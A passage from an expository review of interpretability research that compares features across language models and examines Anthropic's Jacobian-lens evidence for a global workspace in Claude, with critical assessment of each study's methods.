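Researchers can also train a separate autoencoder on each model and match the features afterwards. Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features from different language models by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text, then compared the geometry of the two sets. The geometries were significantly more similar than chance would explain. This supports a type identity claim about the overall arrangement of features, but does not establish one for any particular feature, because the best match for a bridge feature could be a feature for monuments.

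McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that the same features have different directions in different models. The architecture doesn't require two training runs to use the same axes for the residual stream, so the direction that represents the bridge in one model may represent something else in another. McCann tested this on small transformers trained to track nested brackets and on nine seeds of Pythia-70m. At most layers, an autoencoder trained on one Pythia seed reconstructed the other seeds' activations less accurately than predicting the average activation would. McCann then found the rotation that best aligned the activations of each pair of models. After the rotation, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, as we would expect if chance determines each training run's axes.

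Some alignment is plausibly needed, which fits Bali and colleagues' finding that residual streams are stable across seeds according to a measure that ignores rotations. The stronger conclusion, that the features themselves match, is less secure. In the bracket models, the autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise when the noise had the same average and correlations as the real activations. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that two models' activations have a similar overall shape.

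A more direct test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both models. McCann found that the average correlation in Pythia was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. So even after rotation, most features in most layers lack a good match.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the main claim. Before any rotation, the features of different Pythia seeds had matching directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the models' axes differed by a random rotation, the features should have rotated with them. The best match among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity below 0.2. One possible explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random directions and changed little during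 training. The preprint does not report how they were initialised. They were trained on only 65,536 tokens of text per model, about 16 for each feature.

McCann presents the high similarity as the standard evidence for shared features and cites Templeton and colleagues among those who report it. But Templeton and colleagues studied only one model, so they compared dictionaries for the same activations. Lan and colleagues matched features by when they fire. Rotating the residual stream would not disrupt this matching if each model has its own autoencoder.

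One independent researcher wrote the preprint, and its largest models have about 70 million parameters. The abstract says that the rotation also transfers steering vectors between models, but the experiments test those vectors only without the rotation. Testing the idea on larger models takes little compute, and a good replication would start each autoencoder from a different seed and report how many individual features match.

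### What, where and how in two code models

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, splits universality into three questions: which concepts get dedicated neurons, which layers those neurons are in, and how their number changes from layer to layer. The study compares two code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. Programming languages are convenient for this comparison because their grammar supplies a list of concepts in advance.

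For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use it, such as different `for` loops, and 50 in which the same word appears without that role, for instance in a comment. Wilam counted a unit as active if its absolute activation was above 0.5 and kept those active on every prompt in a set. If A is the set for real loops and B is the set for the bare word, then the concept fraction is

|A∖B| / |A|

If 100 units respond to every real loop and 80 of them also respond to the word in comments, the fraction is 0.2.

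The concepts with high fractions were mostly the same in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But concept fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For a group of Python keywords such as `import` and `break`, the number of units rose sharply in Qwen's second and third layers, while in DeepSeek it stayed near zero until about layer 10. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what the models represent, but not for where or how they represent it.

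The agreement on "what" is only a similar ranking, which does not show that the models share any feature. Part of the similarity may come from the prompts, which were the same for both models. Words that are ambiguous without context, such as "for", tended to get lower fractions in Python, and that ambiguity would affect any model that reads them.

The finding about where the concepts are located depends on the measurement. Probes identified the Python constructs with more than 97% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the constructs are readable throughout the model, even though the fraction peaks at layer 19. The threshold of 0.5 may also select different shares of units in models whose activations differ in typical size. Wilam recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks, which Arora and colleagues found to be a poor basis for circuits.

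Wilam also removed the concept-specific units in Qwen while it processed Python. For `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, this hurt the model more on real uses of the construct than on the bare word, and the effect was larger than that of removing the same number of random units. For `break`, removing random units had a larger effect. Nobody has run the same test on DeepSeek, so the evidence that the two models use these units in different layers is causal for Qwen but only correlational for DeepSeek.

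## Words a model is ready to say and the middle layers of Claude

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude first and then worked out what each one meant. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, started from words instead in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They calculated a direction for every token in Claude's vocabulary at every layer, so each direction had a name from the start. They link individual concepts, such as "spider", to individual directions, and they link a function of the mind that neuroscientists call the global workspace to the set of these directions in the middle layers.

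According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. "Accessible" means only that a person can report the information, reason with it and act on it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether access also brings experience.

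Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. They repeated key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and ran some experiments on Opus 4.6. They rescale layer numbers to run from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the stream at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes as each number in the earlier vector changes. The researchers average many such tables into one for each layer:

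J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the final layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers actually stop one layer before the end, because the last layer added noise.) To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own output step:

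lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The result ranks every token by how strongly the activation disposes the model to output it, now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's direction at layer ℓ, called the token's J-lens vector.

Averaging a direction's effects over many texts separates what the direction means from what it does in one prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a push towards "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. Few other texts about spiders involve the number of legs, so the link to "8" mostly averages out and the link to "spider" remains.

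An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation, as Geva and colleagues did with "Iron Man". It assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output vectors are (1, 0) for "ant" and (0, 1) for "spider". If later layers on average turn a middle-layer activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1), the model is ready to say "spider". The Jacobian lens gives that word, while the logit lens gives "ant".

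Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on six sets of prompts that require a known but unspoken intermediate word. The Jacobian lens recovered the word more reliably on all six, though its lead was modest on two. A third method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tended to skip the intermediate word and give the final answer.

### Sparse combinations of words

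The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so any activation can be written as a combination of enough J-lens vectors. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that combine a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set. This part accounts for less than 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

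An activation can be decomposed into J-lens vectors in more than one way. If three J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), then the activation (1, 1) equals the sum of the first two and also about 1.41 times the third. Requiring few vectors favours using the third alone, but in a real model the search picks vectors greedily and can choose ones that are close but wrong. In one arithmetic example, the vectors it found for the intermediate value 21 included those for "26" and "29". The resulting list of words is therefore a good approximate description of an activation, but other lists may fit about as well.

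### Naming a sport

The first property of a workspace is that its contents can be put into words. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activation h:

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two J-lens vectors, c is how much of each the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. If h contains 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.2 of "Rugby", the patched activation contains 0.2 units of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby", and is otherwise unchanged. After this swap at every token position, the model's answer was that it had been thinking of rugby.

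The result follows partly from the method, which selects these vectors for their effect on the model's output. A better test starts from a direction that the lens did not produce. The researchers took the model's average activation before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the resulting vector into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance. They scaled the two parts to equal size and repeated the swap. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with the rest. With pure J-lens vectors, the rate was 88%. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space values at their normal levels, swapping the rest had no effect.

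In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model processed the question. In most trials, the model produced the implanted word when describing the thought, and not earlier in its answer.

### Thinking about fruit while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. In the middle of "crookedly", the readout included "orange", "fruit" and "thinking". When they instead told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

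That baseline makes the model's control look better than it is. Merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the readout nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so much of the effect is priming. Telling the model not to think about the concept put it there about as often as mentioning it did. The best evidence of control is that the concept appeared much less often when the prompt said it was irrelevant to the task than when the prompt merely mentioned it.

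The researchers also checked whether instructions change the model's other representations. Telling the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the readout, but barely moved a separate probe for Python code with its J-space part removed. Real Python code did move the probe. The same pattern held for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. So an instruction can change the label the model is ready to say while barely changing how it represents the text.

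### The spider that nobody mentioned

The evidence on silent reasoning is harder to explain as a by-product of the method. In the question about web-spinning animals, "spider" appears in the readout of the middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer from 8 to 6. The lens identifies the "ant" vector by its effect on making the model say "ant", without using any information about the number of legs.

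On 50 two-step questions, such swaps, using a random replacement from the same category, produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" vector contains a little of "6", because then swapping the animal and swapping the number should work at the same depth.

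The researchers again built directions without the lens, this time from other prompts that imply the same intermediate concept. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part of these directions changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest, which held 85–90% of the variance, worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the J-space values fixed. So the small J-space part has most of the causal effect, and the larger part works mainly by changing the J-space values.

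When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, so the swap did not simply push 63 towards the output. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space.

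Yavuz's groups of 12 neurons could also change answers to two-step questions, but each group worked mainly on its own question. A J-lens vector comes from unrelated text and is the same for every question, so it is a better candidate for a general representation of an intermediate result.

### One swap and many questions about France

A workspace should make one piece of information available to many processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of four prompts about France. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan.

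The full results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each category. The new answer ranked first in 76 swaps (40%), and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The swap mostly failed when the original word was only weakly present in the activation. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them don't correspond to single tokens.

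Anthropic argues that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have affected at most one answer. But the researchers made the swap at every position and across a band of layers, so it would have changed several copies at once if they all used the same direction. The experiment shows that different computations can read a country in the same format, but not that they read it from one place.

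### Tasks that do not need the J-space

According to the theory, well-practised processes run without the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that depend on the same fact about a passage, then swapped that fact in the J-space. One set of passages was in Spanish, and another had lines of a certain length.

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
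| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |
| Give the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | No change |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The word "Spanish" was in the readout during all the language tasks, so the word's presence alone does not show that the model is using it. Line lengths appeared only when the model needed them to answer the question, even though it also needs the length to place its line breaks. Under Harding's criteria, the model would represent the length in both cases, but it would do so in the J-space only when it has to report the length or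 reason about it.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, sparing those for words the model was about to say, over bands of layers of different widths. Predictions changed little on most ordinary text, and performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgements and finding an answer in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero with the widest band, and the quality of translations, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, as one would expect if writing them out replaces storing intermediate results internally.

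The researchers describe the tasks the model still does well as automatic and the others as flexible, but the results don't fit this division neatly. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet the model fell below Haiku's level on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The tasks it still did well mostly let it choose from a few options or copy from the text, while the tasks it did worse on required it to produce its own answer. That explanation has an exception too, since the model went on producing Spanish after the swap.

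Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that, as a working definition, a task could be called "automatic" for a language model if it does not depend on the J-space. But that definition would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true whatever the experiments showed. A fairer test would classify tasks beforehand by some other measure, such as how often similar tasks occur in the training data.

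### Where the band begins and ends

The J-space exists at every layer by definition, but the readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about layer 38, they concentrate on a few words, and the same words stay at the top across many neighbouring tokens. After about layer 92, they switch to the next word of the output. The geometry of the J-lens vectors also changes at roughly these points. Gurnee and colleagues call the layers between these points the "workspace".

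All these measures depend on the lens, which could fail in early layers because they are so far from the output, so the researchers looked for the boundary without it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, activations in early layers changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports the lower boundary, although the change sharpens gradually between about layers 21 and 42. The upper boundary is less certain because the researchers have no principled definition that separates a workspace representation from one that drives the next word.

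The J-lens vector for a word can also have different roles at different layers within the band. The researchers used 63 descriptions that imply something, such as France, without naming it. Removing the France vector from layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France". When the vector was removed from layers 38–54, the model could still name the country, but when asked to name any other country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. Describing a mechanism as "the France direction" is therefore incomplete without specifying the layer.

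### Connections to the rest of the network

If the J-space is a workspace, many parts of the model should read from and write to it. In the middle layers, the next MLP block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplifies the outputs of single neurons only about as much as random directions. When the researchers compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions, the best match was a J-lens vector for 60–65% of neurons in the workspace layers, compared with about 15% in earlier layers.

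These comparisons are less independent than they look. J_ℓ measures how later layers carry a change through to the output, so J-lens vectors will tend to align with directions that those layers amplify. We would therefore expect the method to show some extra connection to the weights even if the model had no workspace.

An ablation gives more direct evidence. The researchers found the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, then set their outputs to zero. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. But the model reported an implanted thought only 9% of the time, down from 54%, while zeroing random heads did not reduce this rate. These heads seem to matter much more for moving J-space content between tokens than for ordinary prediction.

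### What the lens leaves out

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so for a question whose unspoken step is "photosynthesis", it gives "phot". A second method builds a vector for a longer word from the model's activations just before it would output that word. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which the vectors for the names' first tokens could not do. The new vectors sometimes give the final answer instead of the unspoken step, as the tuned lens does.

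A readout is also only a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts, and they do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

The evidence for tying a word to a direction is strong by the standards of the earlier cases, at least for countries and many intermediate concepts. The concept is readable, the model uses it, and changing it produces specific mistakes. The direction also seems to follow meaning more than spelling. When the model answered a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long". But most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside the concept's J-lens vector. The vector for "spider" is therefore more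 accurately described as the part of the concept that Claude reports and reasons with than as Claude's concept of a spider.

### Having the functions and being a workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the work a landmark in consciousness research. Anthropic invited their commentary, and the experiments changed partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is informed but not fully independent. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that a conscious machine must make information globally available and monitor itself. They think the J-space meets the first requirement and see preliminary signs of the second.

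They also list differences from the brain:

- Ignition: information enters the brain's workspace in a sudden, all-or-none way. The mixed-country experiment, which Gurnee and colleagues added after the first draft of the commentary, shows something similar, but Dehaene and Naccache still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated.
- Capacity: about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four items.
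- Anatomy: the theory predicts dedicated neurons with long connections. The J-space uses the same units as everything else.
- Recurrence: loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, but a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers.

The difference in capacity may be smaller than it seems. Several vectors can describe one idea, and in lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readout at a time, and one or two at any single layer. The lack of loops may also matter less than it seems, because successive layers can carry out successive steps, and the model's output becomes part of its input as it writes.

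The J-space can be read more modestly as a kind of working memory, a small store for things in current use. Its limited capacity and its role in holding intermediate results fit this reading. When the model had to hold a concept and do arithmetic at the same time, the two almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials instead of 95%. But two unrelated concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance, so they did not compete. A transformer also needs such a store less, because attention can retrieve what it computed at earlier tokens. The results might fit an even simpler description, in which the J-space is a common format that middle layers use to pass on results that later layers may need to put into words. This would explain the swaps without assuming competition for entry or a central place where information meets.

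Whether that counts as a global workspace depends on how much of the theory the definition includes. Claude has something close to one if the term means a limited set of representations that a system can report, control and use in many tasks, with the exceptions already noted for numbers and factual recall. A stricter definition also requires separate specialised processors that compete for entry and receive signals back through loops. Nobody has shown that Claude has a workspace of that kind, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim it. The problem of multiple realisability returns here, because a definition broad enough to cover both brains and transformers cannot be used to predict recurrent loops or dedicated cells in either.

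The definition has large consequences for Dehaene and Naccache, because they hold that being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". Other theories tie consciousness to biology or to a system's physical structure, and experiments on computation cannot test those theories. Anthropic states that its results do not show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

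In one experiment, removing part of the J-space made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe their own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, while disturbances of the same size elsewhere had little effect. The removal also flattened their descriptions of other people's experiences in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, which a model could do without having any experiences.

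### Other Claude models and open models

All the models in the main study are from one developer, so they may share training data and methods. The finding is fairly consistent across them. Two-step swaps work in all three sizes, and the J-space is already present in a base model before Anthropic trains it as an assistant. In Haiku 4.5, however, fewer swaps succeed, and the text is less coherent when part of the J-space is missing. How the J-space depends on model size and when it forms during training are still open questions.

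Some of these findings have precedents. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues had used the logit lens to find the unspoken step in answering a question in middle layers and to redirect the answer. Janiak and colleagues had found that the response of middle layers switches sharply as the input changes gradually, much as in the mixed-country experiment.

Anthropic also released code for the method, and the interpretability website Neuronpedia offers readouts for open-weight models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on one such model, as he describes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). His results make it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, but a partial replication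 in one model does not establish that language models in general have a workspace.

The Jacobian lens makes models easier to compare in one respect. McCann had to rotate one model's activations to match another's before comparing features, but a researcher with the lens can swap "spider" for "ant" in any model whose vocabulary has both words. The same tests would still have to succeed in each model, because a shared name doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism.

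In Claude, the band runs from a little over a third of the way through the network to just before the end, though Gurnee and colleagues note that the boundaries are more gradual in some models. Their experiments do not establish whether the band lies at a similar relative depth in other developers' models. The mixed-country experiment would be a good way to find out, because it locates the start of the band without the lens. If the abrupt switching began about a third of the way through models with quite different numbers of layers, and two-step swaps started to work at the same depth, that would support a type identity claim about position as well as function.
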